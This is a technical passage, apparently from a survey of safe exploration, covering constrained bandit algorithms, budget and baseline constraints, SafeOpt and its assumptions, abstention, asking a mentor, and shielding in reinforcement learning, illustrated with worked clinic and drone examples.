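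R-COLTS requires only that some action satisfy the constraints. In each round it draws many vectors ζ, solves the problem for each one, and plays the solution with the highest predicted reward. With a failure probability of 5%, it makes about 90 draws in round 10,000, so that at least one is almost certainly favorable. This resembles TSBU's use of a posterior quantile, since the largest of many draws behaves like a high quantile.

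The table follows Gangrade and Saligrama's comparison and omits constants and logarithms. A conic program is a convex problem with curved constraints, which takes longer to solve than a linear program.

| Method | Assumption | Regret | Total violation | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic reward, cautious costs (such as LC-LUCB) | Known safe action | F·d√T | 0 | NP-hard in general |
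| The same, relaxed | Known safe action | F·d^1.5 √T | 0 | about 2d conic programs |
| Safe-LTS | Known safe action | F·d^1.5 √T | 0 | one conic program |
| S-COLTS | Known safe action | F·d^1.5 √T | 0 | one linear program |
| DOSS | Some action is safe | d√T | d√T | NP-hard |
| E-COLTS | Some action has a margin | smallest F·d^1.5 √T, plus a term in 1/margin⁴ | d^1.5 √T | one linear program |
| R-COLTS | Some action is safe | d^1.5 √T | d^1.5 √T | about ln t linear programs |

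Each efficient method in the table has an extra factor of √d in its regret bound, as do all known efficient algorithms for linear bandits with large action sets. Among the methods with no violations, S-COLTS reduces the computation but does not change the regret bound.

### Experiments with COLTS

Gangrade and Saligrama tested the algorithms in 100 runs of 50,000 rounds each, on one problem with nine features and nine constraints where doing nothing was always safe. They used noise about ten times smaller than the theory requires, after pilot runs showed that this was enough for frequent optimism.

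With one draw per round and no forced exploration, the median regret was about 600, while d√(T ln T) is about 6,600. The violations were much larger than the regret and totaled roughly 3,300, an average excess of about 0.07 per round against a limit of 0.27 on each constraint. The total may grow like √T, but at this horizon a typical round was still well over the limit. A second draw per round reduced the regret considerably and raised the violations slightly, and a third made less difference.

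In the comparison of strict methods, neither S-COLTS nor Safe-LTS broke a limit in any run, although the guarantee allowed for a 10% failure probability. S-COLTS had slightly lower regret. All 100 runs took 18.7 minutes with S-COLTS and 96.7 minutes with Safe-LTS, or roughly 0.2 and 1.2 milliseconds per decision. That difference doesn't matter to a clinic but could matter to a system that makes thousands of decisions a second. Gangrade and Saligrama did not run DOSS, which was computationally infeasible at this size. Results from a single problem may not carry over to others.

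### Contexts and later work

Assuming a known safe action is more demanding when there are contexts. LC-LUCB and S-COLTS work if one action is safe for every patient by a definite margin and the set of possible feature vectors has a suitable shape. "No treatment" may qualify, but a standard dose that is safe for adults may not be safe for children. A known safe policy, which assigns each kind of patient a safe treatment, would be a more realistic assumption. The margin then varies from patient to patient, and the learner cannot tell how far to scale back for a kind of patient it has never seen. Gangrade and Saligrama describe this as an open problem. R-COLTS avoids this difficulty because it does not rely on a safe action, but it breaks the limit while it learns.

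Later work extends these ideas to other constraints and systems. Dragazis and Pacchiano's method for limits on the actual cost also relies on adjustable doses, and its factor of 1 + 1/τ has the same origin as the factor in Safe-LTS. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (2026) covers linear-quadratic control, in which each action also changes the state of a machine that the controller must keep near a target. It establishes regret of order √T, up to logarithms, for a controller that satisfies its constraints at every time step. These are chance constraints, which must hold with a prescribed probability.

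## Constraints on running totals: budgets and baselines

A limit that applies to every round rules out an untried action if one bad result could violate the limit. With a limit on a running total, the learner can try the action and make up for a bad result in other rounds. A budget limits the total money or supplies the learner uses. A baseline constraint requires the learner's total reward not to fall too far behind what a default action would have earned.

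### Spending a fixed budget

In the model that Badanidiyuru and colleagues call bandits with knapsacks, each play earns a reward and uses one or more resources. Each resource has a fixed budget B, and the process stops when any budget runs out. For example, a retailer with 1,000 items and unknown demand can treat possible prices as the actions and the stock as the budget.

Suppose the clinic has 10,000 patients and 2,000 units of donated blood. The standard treatment cures 50% of patients and needs no blood. A moderate treatment cures 60%, and one patient in ten needs a unit. The strong treatment cures 70%, and four in ten need a unit. If everyone gets the strong treatment, the blood runs out after about 5,000 patients, 3,500 of whom recover. If everyone gets the moderate one, 6,000 recover and half the blood is left. Giving the strong treatment to a third of the patients and the moderate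 one to the rest uses all the blood and cures 6,333.

The learner can find this mixture by setting a penalty per unit of blood, measured in recoveries, and subtracting the penalty for the expected blood use from each recovery rate.

| Treatment | Recovery rate | Blood per patient | Score at price 1/3 | Score at price 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Moderate | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.567 | 0.500 |
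| Strong | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.567 | 0.300 |

At a penalty of 1/3 per unit of blood, the moderate and strong treatments tie, so the best plan mixes them. If the penalty were lower, the learner would always choose the strong treatment and run out of blood. If it were slightly higher, the learner would always choose the moderate treatment and leave blood unused. With only 500 units, the right penalty is 1, and the best plan splits the patients between the standard and moderate treatments.

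One of the paper's two algorithms learns these prices. It raises the price of a resource that is running down quickly relative to the others, including time. In each round it plays the action with the highest ratio of reward to consumption weighted by these prices, using optimistic estimates of both.

The benchmark, OPT, is the expected reward of the best policy that knows all the averages and can adapt to the remaining supplies. Computing it exactly is probably intractable, so Badanidiyuru and colleagues compare their algorithms with the best fixed mixture in a linear program, whose value is at least OPT. Up to logarithms, the regret is

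√(K·OPT) + OPT·√(K/B),

and no algorithm can do better in the worst case, again up to logarithms. In the clinic the two terms are about 138 and 245 recoveries. The second is 4% of OPT with 2,000 units of blood and would be 39% with 20 units. A small budget makes learning expensive because every trial of a blood-hungry treatment leaves less blood for later patients.

### Saving up for exploration

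A company may accept some lost revenue while it tests a new website, but not so much that it runs short of cash. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, give the learner a default action with mean reward μ₀ and require that, after every round t,

total mean reward so far ≥ (1−α)·μ₀·t.

With α = 0.1, the learner may never be more than 10% behind where the default would have put it.

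Suppose the clinic's default treatment has a recovery rate of 0.50. The constraint then requires 0.45 expected recoveries per patient, so each patient on the default adds 0.05 to an allowance. An untried treatment might cure nobody, so giving it to one patient could use up 0.45 of the allowance. The clinic therefore gives the default to nine patients, tries the new treatment on the tenth, and then builds up the allowance again.

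Conservative UCB, from Wu and colleagues, applies this rule to an upper confidence bound algorithm. It finds the action with the highest upper bound and plays it when the allowance would stay at or above zero even if every tried action were only as good as its lower bound. Otherwise it plays the default. The check also applies the latest lower bounds to earlier plays, so good results on a treatment restore the allowance that its first trials used up.

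If the new treatment cures 70% of patients, and its observed rate stays close to that, this happens quickly. With the confidence intervals halved in width to suit yes/no outcomes, and a 5% failure probability, the lower bound stays at zero for the first ten trials, which take 100 patients. After 20 trials the bound is 0.15, so each of those trials counts as 0.15 recoveries. The total number of default patients levels off at about 140, around the fortieth trial. From about the 150th trial on, the lower bound is above 0.45 and further trials add to the allowance. Giving those 140 patients the default instead of the new treatment loses about 140 × 0.20 = 28 recoveries.

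If the new treatment cures only 30% of patients, the clinic needs about 240 trials to rule it out, spread over roughly 1,950 patients. The delay does not reduce the number of cures, because the default treatment is better.

Regret is measured against the best single action, with no constraint. Conservative UCB's regret is at most of order

√(KT·L) + K·L/(αμ₀),

where K counts the actions other than the default and L is a logarithmic factor. The first term is the usual regret and the second comes from the constraint. A simpler method, which plays only the default until it has saved enough for a whole run of ordinary exploration, multiplies the regret by 1/(αμ₀) instead. If ordinary exploration could lose 500 recoveries, this method would have to give the default to 10,000 patients first.

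The additive term is unavoidable. For some problems, any algorithm that meets the constraint has regret of at least K/(51·αμ₀), even if the constraint applies only to the final total. The upper bound is still loose. In the example with the 70% treatment, the term for the constraint exceeds 7,000 lost recoveries over 10,000 patients, but the clinic could lose at most 2,000.

The learner does not need to know μ₀, but estimating it raises the constant in the main part of the extra term from 6 to 7. If an adversary sets the rewards of the other actions, the extra term in Wu and colleagues' bound grows to K·L²/(αμ₀)², and they leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this increase.

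The simulations also included an older algorithm that has to satisfy the constraint only at the end. It had low regret because it could explore early, but it violated the constraint in the first rounds. For a company that needs cash every month, meeting the target after five years would not be enough.

The constraints above apply to expected rewards, whereas *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) constrains the reward the learner actually receives and assumes that the default's reward is a known constant. A clinic could not use this version, because if its first patient got the default and did not recover, the total would be 0, already below the limit of 0.45.

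### Thompson sampling under a budget

The algorithms above use confidence bounds. *Thompson Sampling for Constrained Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) adapts Thompson sampling to both kinds of constraint for linear models with d features. Its budget algorithm repeats the following steps.

1. Estimate the reward vector and one consumption vector per resource by least squares.
2. Draw a random reward vector around its estimate.
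3. Add up the estimated consumption vectors, each multiplied by its resource's current price, and draw one random vector around the sum.
4. Play the action with the highest drawn reward minus Z times its drawn consumption.
5. Raise the price of any resource used faster than B/T per round, lower the others, and stop if a budget has run out.

The prices in step 3 are at most 1, so Z is the highest price the algorithm can put on a unit of budget. Z must be at least OPT/B, the average reward per unit of budget, but not much larger, so the learner needs a rough estimate of OPT in advance. In the clinic, OPT/B is about 3.2, well above the right price of 1/3.

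The single draw in step 3, like the shared noise in COLTS, keeps the chance of a favorable draw from shrinking as the number of resources grows.

The regret is of order (OPT/B + 1)·d√T, up to logarithmic factors, measured against the best fixed policy that meets the budget on average. This matches the bound for the earlier confidence-bound method except for a logarithmic factor in the number of actions. The factor OPT/B + 1 is 4.2 with 2,000 units of blood and 12 with 500 units, where OPT is 5,500.

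### Thompson sampling with a baseline

Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues extended conservative bandits to contextual problems in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016). Their default is a policy, such as a company's current strategy, that may choose a different action for each customer. The company knows the policy's expected rewards from past data.

Deb and colleagues' second algorithm uses the same setting. In each round it draws a reward vector and finds the best action for it. It then estimates the total reward so far from the drawn values, subtracts a buffer for errors in the draws and estimates, and plays the action only if the result still meets the baseline. The buffer has to be larger than for a confidence-bound method because a draw that is high by chance can inflate the estimate of past rewards.

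The regret has the usual d^1.5 √T or d√(T ln K) term for linear Thompson sampling, plus the loss from the rounds on the baseline. If the baseline always earns r and is always worse than the best action by Δ, this loss is proportional to

Δ / (αr·(αr + Δ)).

With r = 0.50, Δ = 0.20 and α = 0.1, this factor is 16. Tightening α to 0.01 raises it to 195. With α at 0.1, a baseline only 0.01 worse than the best action lowers it to 3.3, because the learner then loses little by falling back on the baseline. The factor is multiplied by up to d³ and by ln²T, so the bound is no use as a forecast for a clinic with thousands of patients. Deb and colleagues report no experiments for either algorithm, so the paper has no evidence on whether the Thompson versions do better in practice than the confidence-bound ones.

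### Meeting the baseline in every round

A constraint on the running total limits the company's overall loss but still allows poor outcomes for individual customers. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) instead requires the mean reward of every action the learner takes to be at least (1−α) times the baseline's. High rewards in earlier rounds do not loosen this limit, so the learner can explore only with actions that are almost as good as the baseline or better.

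Their algorithm, stage-wise conservative linear Thompson sampling, keeps the actions that meet the requirement under every plausible reward vector. It plays the best of these for a random draw, but only once it has enough data in every direction. Until then it plays the baseline action with a small random change,

(1−ρ)·baseline + ρ·(random direction).

In one example, the baseline's mean reward is 0.5 and α is 0.2, so no action may have a mean reward below 0.4. With ρ = 0.05, the changed baseline has a mean reward of 0.475 on average. In the worst direction, the change can lower the mean to about 0.44.

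The random change is essential because repeating the baseline exactly would give no information about other directions. On average, each changed play adds some information in every direction. Once the information in the least explored direction is of order ln T, the best action is certain to be on the cautious list, because its reward exceeds the requirement by a fixed amount. The algorithm therefore plays the baseline on the order of ln T times, compared with √T in Khezeli and Bitar's earlier bound for this problem. For a fixed number of features, total regret is of order √T ln^1.5 T, the same rate as for linear Thompson sampling without a constraint.

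The logarithmic bound on baseline plays has a large constant. For the example above, with T = 10,000 and a 5% failure probability, its first term alone exceeds 150,000. The algorithm did much better in simulation than this bound suggests. Its expected reward stayed above 0.4 throughout the first 3,000 rounds and rose as the estimates improved. Over 100 random problems on a disk, its regret also varied much less than that of Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm. If the baseline's reward is unknown, the bound on baseline plays grows by a factor of about (2−α)², which is 3.2 here.

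The theorem assumes a convex action set, so small changes are always possible. For unrelated treatments, requiring the constraint to hold in every round would forbid all trials, as it does with a hard limit on costs.

### Using any regression model

Linear models are often too simple for real contexts. SquareCB, which Foster and Rakhlin published in 2020, works with any model that predicts the result of each action in each context, such as a decision tree or a neural network. It turns the predictions directly into probabilities. The action with the lowest predicted loss is the leader, and any other action gets probability

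1 / (K + γ·gap),

where the gap is its predicted loss minus the leader's. The leader gets the remaining probability. With three actions, γ = 100 and gaps of 0.05 and 0.20, the probabilities are 0.83, 0.125 and 0.043. The regret depends on the model only through Reg, its total squared prediction error over the run. For a linear model with d features, Reg grows like d ln T.

To add a cost limit, one can run SquareCB on the predicted loss plus a weight times the predicted cost. Slivkins, Sankararaman and Foster did this in 2023, adjusting the weight according to how far past costs were above or below the limit. Sarkar and Sinha point out that this method assumes a known safety margin and a budget that grows in proportion to T. Their method makes neither assumption and allows an adversary to choose the contexts.

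Sarkar and Sinha base the weight on the total excess cost so far. In one version, it is twice the excess divided by √(KT·Reg). The clinic's limit on serious side effects is 10%, and the standard treatment causes them in 5% of patients and the strong one in 20%. The two treatments score equally when the weight is 0.20/0.15 = 1.33. With 10,000 patients and Reg = 2 ln T ≈ 18, the weight reaches 1.33 only after the clinic has had about 400 more serious side effects than the limit allows. The proven bounds on regret and total excess are both of order √K · T^(3/4) · Reg^(1/4) if the benchmark is the best mixture within the limit. They improve to √(KT·Reg), up to logarithms, if the benchmark may use only actions that never exceed the limit.

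In another version of the knapsack problem, the learner continues after the budget runs out. The regret is again of order √(KT·Reg), but the bound on total spending includes a term of B ln T, so the learner could spend several times its budget and still satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee is therefore no use when the budget can't be exceeded, as in a clinic that has only 2,000 units of blood.

The November 2026 method by Pandit and colleagues instead computes the weight afresh in each round from the current predictions.

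1. If the predicted average cost is within the limit with a weight of zero, use zero.
2. Otherwise, raise the weight until the predicted average cost equals the limit. If the cost jumps past the limit at some weight, mix the probabilities from just before and just after the jump.
3. Never go above 2/δ, where δ is the safety margin of the safest policy.

In the clinic, with accurate predictions and γ = 100, 95% of patients would get the strong treatment at a weight of zero, and the side-effect rate would be 19%. At a weight of 1.4, exactly one third would get it, and the rate would be 10%.

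The regret against the best policy within the limit is of order √(KT·Reg)/δ, where δ is the margin. The positive-part violation, in which safe rounds cannot offset unsafe ones, is of order √(KT·Reg), with no 1/δ factor. To show this, Pandit and colleagues first prove that the regret plus 2/δ times the violation is at most of order √(KT·Reg)/δ. The learner can beat the benchmark only by breaking the limit, and each unit of violation gains at most 1/δ in reward, so a violation of V means the regret is at least −V/δ. The sum is therefore at least V/δ, and multiplying through by δ bounds V by order √(KT·Reg).

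The theorem needs a known margin and, for a limit averaged over contexts, the distribution of contexts. Both were available in the drone and building experiments, where violations were 6 to 9 times lower than with the two older methods, which track past costs. Regret on the drone was also lower, at 57 compared with 94 and 88 after 200,000 flights. The older methods' weights kept swinging after they had settled, and their policies crossed the limit four times as often on the drone and nine times as often in the building.

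The cap matters only if it is too low. The drone needed a weight of about 1.2, and caps of 5, 10 and 100 gave the same results. With a cap of 0.1, the average overshoot stayed near 2.0 cm, above the 1.75 cm limit.

### When a running total is an acceptable meaning of safety

A hard limit on the total is enough for a supply such as blood or cash, as it was for the advertising budget. A baseline on revenue is reasonable if the company checks it in every round and could survive the largest shortfall the baseline allows.

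A baseline on patients' recoveries is harder to defend, because the patients who build up the allowance are not the ones who bear the risk. Suppose the clinic gives 10,000 patients the default and the committee then approves a new treatment. The allowance is 500 expected recoveries, enough to give 1,111 patients a treatment that cures nobody. Conservative UCB would stop after about 26, because by then the treatment's upper bound is below 0.50. Only the learning rule stops it that early, and if the treatment takes a month to show its effects, the clinic might treat hundreds before it gets the first results. If the allowance had started empty, the clinic could have tried the treatment on only one patient in ten.

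Capping the allowance at 0.45 would prevent the clinic from ever giving two patients in a row a treatment that might cure nobody. The baseline constraint would still hold, because the cap only makes the clinic use the default more often.

A baseline on reward also places no limit on harms that the reward does not measure. The strong treatment cures 70% of patients, so each patient who takes it adds 0.25 to the true allowance, even though one in five has a serious side effect. The clinic would need a separate limit on side effects, applied to each patient.

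## Nonlinear problems: growing a safe region, abstaining and asking for help

When the true mean cost of dose x was x², a clinic that assumed a linear cost allowed doses far above the safe maximum of about 0.55. The clinic doesn't need to assume linearity if it knows that the mean cost never changes by more than L per unit of dose. The cost function is then Lipschitz continuous, with Lipschitz constant L. If a dose has mean cost c ≤ τ, every dose within (τ − c)/L of it is also safe.

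For doses between 0 and 1 the slope of x² is at most 2, so L = 2 is valid here. The clinic starts at the safe dose of 0.3 and measures its mean cost as 0.09, to within 0.01. The true cost is therefore at most 0.10, which is 0.20 below the limit of 0.3. The cost rises by at most 2 per unit of dose, so raising the dose by 0.10, to 0.4, is safe. The measured cost there is 0.16, which certifies a dose of 0.465, and the next two steps reach 0.502 and 0.521. The steps shrink as the dose approaches 0.539, where the measured cost plus the possible error equals the limit.

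If L is set too high, the steps are smaller and the clinic can get stuck. If it can offer only multiples of 0.05, it reaches 0.45 with L = 2, but with L = 5 it never leaves 0.3, because the first step would be only 0.04.

### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) combined this rule with a statistical model in an algorithm called SafeOpt. A single unknown function f gives the reward, and safety means that f never falls below a threshold h. For example, electrical stimulation of an injured spinal cord should never produce too weak a response. Later versions add separate functions for harms.

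The model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby points tend to have similar values. A formula called the kernel sets how similar they are. After some measurements, the model gives a mean and a standard deviation at every point, including untried ones. SafeOpt needs a starting set of points known to be safe. Each round has five steps.

1. For each point, compute an interval of β standard deviations on either side of the mean.
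2. Certify every point that must be safe, given L and the pessimistic estimate at some point already certified.
3. List the certified points that might enlarge the set, meaning that a result at the optimistic end of the interval would certify a new point.
4. List the certified points that might be optimal, meaning that their optimistic estimate is at least the best pessimistic estimate in the set.
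5. Measure the point on either list with the widest interval.

The third step matters because a learner that only seeks high rewards may never test the edge of its safe region. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a rule that plays the certified point with the highest optimistic estimate. That rule sometimes skipped low-reward points just above the threshold and so never found the better points beyond them. Thompson sampling on the certified set would have the same weakness, since it rarely plays a point that is unlikely to be the best.

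With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never measures an unsafe point, and after enough measurements it identifies a point within ε of the best one it can reach. The bound on the number of measurements at least quadruples when ε is halved, and it also grows with the size of the reachable set. The theorem doesn't bound the reward lost along the way. *Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) gave the first bounds for this problem in which regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T.

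### Safe points that the learner cannot reach

The best reachable point may be much worse than the best safe point. Soup is safe to store below about 5°C or above about 60°C, but bacteria multiply quickly in between. Suppose a caterer starts with a refrigerator at 2°C and raises the temperature in certified steps. If bacterial growth reaches the limit at 5°C and changes by at most L per degree, then growth at 2°C is at most 3L below the limit. The rule divides this margin by L, so it certifies at most 3 more degrees. The same argument applies at every temperature below 5°C, so the certified region never extends past 5°C to the safe temperatures above 60°C, however much data the caterer collects.

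If 30% of customers like the soup cold and 80% like it hot, a caterer who serves only cold soup satisfies 5,000 fewer customers over 10,000 servings. The caterer may still have almost no regret against the best reachable temperature, the benchmark Sui and colleagues use. The loss works like an exclusion cost and comes from the starting set. If someone with outside knowledge approves 65°C in advance, the caterer can explore both regions.

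### The constants that users rarely know

SafeOpt's guarantee requires L and a second constant, B, which bounds the function's norm. The norm grows with the size of the function and with how sharply the function varies, as judged by the kernel. It sets the width of the intervals, because a valid β is always larger than the norm.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that this makes the guarantee unusable. An engineer may know how fast a temperature can rise, but no known method turns such knowledge into a bound on the norm. The bound can't be found by trial and error either, because safety has to hold from the first measurement. Every implementation Fiedler and colleagues knew of set β by hand instead, typically at 2, 3 or 4.

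One simulation ran SafeOpt 10,000 times in each setting on a function with a norm of 10. With β = 2, SafeOpt measured an unsafe point in 2,862 runs. With the proper formula for β but an assumed norm of 2.5, it did so in 1,338 runs, although the chosen failure probability of 1% allows for about 100. With the true norm there were no violations. The Lipschitz constant L was valid, so the violations came from confidence intervals that were too narrow. This is only one test function, but it met SafeOpt's other assumptions, which a real machine may not.

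Overestimating the function's norm is safe but can stop exploration altogether. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) ran SafeOpt on a function with a norm of 5. With a guess of 25, it did not find the optimum in the time allowed, and with a guess of 1, it measured unsafe points.

### Replies to the objection

Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, which drops the norm, keeps L and adds a limit E on the error of a single measurement. A new point is safe if the measured cost at a certified point, plus E, plus L times the distance, is at most τ. With a measured cost of 0.10, E = 0.05 and L = 2, the clinic can raise the dose by 0.075. If E and L are both correct, every measurement is certain to be safe.

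The Gaussian process then affects only which certified point the learner tries next, so any rule, including Thompson sampling, could make that choice without affecting safety. However, LoSBO has not been proven to explore the whole reachable set, and it is poorly suited to yes/no outcomes because one patient's result can differ from the true side-effect rate by nearly 1. Users also still have to find L, which *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes as "not trivial" in practice.

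Others estimate the norm from data. Tokmak and colleagues generate 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements, compute their norms and use a value near the top of the range. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low for only two. Their algorithm tuned a controller that balances a real pendulum for 30 iterations without an unsafe trial. But the proof assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones, which they acknowledge amounts to a prior. With their settings, the guarantee also allows a chance of about 11% of an unsafe trial.

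A finite number of measurements can show that a function's RKHS norm is at least some value, but in general can't rule out a larger one. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) write that no general solution exists so far. They get around the problem by assuming that the function is smoother than the kernel requires, and extrapolating from how the estimate rises as the measurements become denser. Their method needs exact measurements and safe access to the function, which is realistic when engineers are approximating a controller they can already compute, but not when a clinic is looking for safe doses.

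Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, use neither constant. They draw many random functions that fit the data from a distribution the user supplies, and take the highest and lowest value at each point as the interval. This even allows for functions with sudden jumps, if the distribution includes them. Again, safety depends on whether the distribution describes the real system.

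Another approach limits how often violations happen. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026), the user picks a violation rate α, and the algorithm widens its intervals when violations become too frequent. With α = 1%, up to 100 of 10,000 patients could receive a treatment that breaks the constraint. The number of allowed violations grows in proportion to T, so the guarantee is weaker than that of soft enforcement, but it needs no smoothness constant.

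Avery and colleagues also let the constraint depend on how the same patient would have done on the standard treatment, which the clinic never observes. They use records of earlier patients to compute a cautious upper estimate of that outcome. A new drug that lowers blood pressure by 12 points passes if the upper estimate for the standard drug is 14 and the allowed shortfall is 3.

### Abstaining

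Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. A delivery drone, for example, can stay on the ground or fly with its current software. The context x describes the conditions, and its distance from the origin measures how much they differ from those in which the software works well. The reward for committing is positive at the origin and changes by at most L per unit of distance. Regret is measured against the better of the two options in each round.

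Standard bandit algorithms try every action at least once, which can be disastrous in this setting. If extreme contexts are common enough that a context's expected distance from the origin is infinite, any learner that always commits to an action in the first round can have infinite expected regret.

In some problems, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T, however cautious it is. Suppose every context is at distance T, and flying there either always earns 1 or always loses LT − 1. The learner can find out which only by flying. A single flight may lose an amount proportional to T, and never flying may forgo a total reward of T.

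Liaw and Plaut's algorithm explores only in moderately unfamiliar contexts. It divides the context space into cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)), where n is the number of features.

1. If the context is in a cube entirely farther than ln T from the origin, abstain.
2. Otherwise, commit unless the data show that committing loses reward on average in that cube, even after allowing for noise and for differences within the cube.

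With T = 10,000 and L = 1, the trusted region has a radius of about 9.2, so a single flight inside it loses at most about that much. The learner is pessimistic outside the region and optimistic inside it. Its expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise. The second term is the reward the learner may forgo by abstaining in unfamiliar conditions. If the probability of a distance beyond r falls like e^(−r/2), this term is about 100 over 10,000 rounds. If it falls only like 1/r, the term is about 1,090.

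The first term is much larger. With one feature, L + σ² = 1 and no hidden constants, this term is about 39,000 at T = 10,000, while a drone that never flies loses at most 10,000. The term drops below T only after about 25 million rounds. The learner must also know L and σ² in advance.

The definition of catastrophe is also open to question. Because the radius grows with T, the algorithm accepts larger single losses in longer runs, on the assumption that later rewards can make up for them. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that every error in their model can be repaired if T is large enough, but later rewards cannot make up for a fatal crash, however long the run.

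### Asking for help

Abstaining doesn't help when doing nothing is dangerous, as for a driverless car in the middle of a motorway. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead let the learner ask a mentor, who then chooses the action for that round. The payoff of a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in it, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. The learner never observes payoffs and learns only from the mentor's choices.

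The main assumption is that experience carries over between similar cases. If the mentor chose an action for one patient, using it on another patient at distance s is at most L·s worse than what the mentor would choose for that patient.

This is not enough by itself. Suppose there are a million rounds, contexts spread evenly between 0 and 1, L = 1 and a learner that may ask the mentor 1,000 questions. Divide the contexts into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a risk that averages 1 in 40,000 and falls to zero at the section's edges. The learner asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, and there it guesses wrong about half the time. It therefore makes roughly 450,000 risky choices, and its chance of surviving them all is about e^(−11), or less than 1 in 50,000. The mentor would survive for certain. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the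 worst case, any learner whose number of questions grows more slowly than T has regret that approaches 1, the highest possible value.

The learner therefore also has to know that the mentor's policy belongs to a fairly simple class. One example is a doctor who gives the stronger drug to everyone above some unknown age. For that class, the theorem also requires that the contexts be somewhat random, so that an adversary can't place patients exactly where the learner is unsure. The algorithm gives every candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. In each round it follows a policy drawn at random according to the weights, but asks the mentor in two situations:

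- at random, with a fixed small probability
- whenever it has no recorded case close to the current one in which the mentor chose the proposed action

The learner asks the mentor questions at random to limit the number of mistakes, and also asks about unfamiliar cases so that any mistake is small. For example, with one feature and a million rounds, it asks at random in 10% of rounds and treats two cases as close if they are within 0.0001 of each other. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes, each of which adds at most 0.0001 to the risk when L = 1, for a total of about 0.01. The mentor answers about 100,000 random questions and up to about 10,000 about unfamiliar cases.

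In general, with n features, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. The added risk of catastrophe over the whole run and the share of rounds in which the learner asks therefore both go to zero as T grows, but slowly when there are many features. With ten features and a million rounds, these formulas give an added risk of about 0.5 and questions in about 72% of rounds.

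## Safe exploration in reinforcement learning

When a clinic treats each patient only once, one patient's treatment does not affect the next patient. If the same patient returns several times, each treatment changes the patient's condition, and so which treatments are safe at the next visit. Reinforcement learning studies problems of this kind. The patient's condition is the state, and a whole course of treatment is an episode of H steps. A policy is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, for every state and step. In this section, S is the number of states, K the number of actions and T the number of episodes. Regret is the expected total reward of the best policy that meets the constraints minus the learner's expected total reward, summed over all episodes.

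### Harmless actions that lead to a dead end

Suppose a clinic sees every patient twice and may not use a treatment that seriously harms more than 10% of patients. At the first visit, drugs X and Y each harm 5%. For patients who took Y, either drug again carries a 5% risk at the second visit. But X leaves patients sensitive to both drugs, which then harm 30% of them at the second visit, and giving no treatment also harms 30% because of relapses. Both drugs are within the limit at the first visit, yet a patient who starts with X reaches a state with no safe action.

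A committee that checks each drug separately would miss this and approve X. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, instead define safety backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step, an action is safe if its mean cost is at most τ. At every earlier step, it must also lead only to states that still have a safe action. In this example, the clinic may give X at the second visit but not at the first. Because every possible next state counts, X would be unsafe at the first visit even if it made only one patient in a thousand sensitive.

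If a committee can list in advance the actions that never lead to a dead end, the learner can avoid dead ends by using only those actions. Thompson sampling then draws a complete model of the environment, including how patients' conditions change, and follows the best policy for that model that uses only approved actions.

Zuo and colleagues study a learner that is not given a list of safe actions. It keeps every action until the data show that the action costs too much or can lead to a dead end, much as TOPSI does for single-step problems. Its regret and its positive-part violation, summed over all steps, both grow like √T in the worst case. The constraint can make the rewards easier to learn by removing actions with highly random outcomes. For example, if a safe path includes at most two random transitions, and the possible next states differ in value by at most 0.2, those transitions add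 at most 0.02 to the variance of the total reward. When every safe policy has a deterministic total reward, regret grows only like a power of ln T.

### Shielding

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the list of safe actions automatically. Before learning starts, they build a program called a shield from a formal statement of what must never happen and a rough model of the environment. They treat safety as a game against the environment, and the shield permits an action only if the learner can still avoid a violation afterwards, whatever moves the model allows the environment to make.

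One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening it at 94 litres would cause no immediate harm, but 6 litres could flow in before the valve is allowed to close.

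The shield can act before the learner chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions. This is masking with a list that depends on the state. The shield can also act after the choice and replace an unsafe action with a safe one, like the fallback in the clinic. The learner may also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. In a bandit problem, a Thompson sampler that ranked the actions by their draws would behave exactly as it does with masking. A shield that replaces actions has to stay on after training, because the learner may still prefer unsafe actions.

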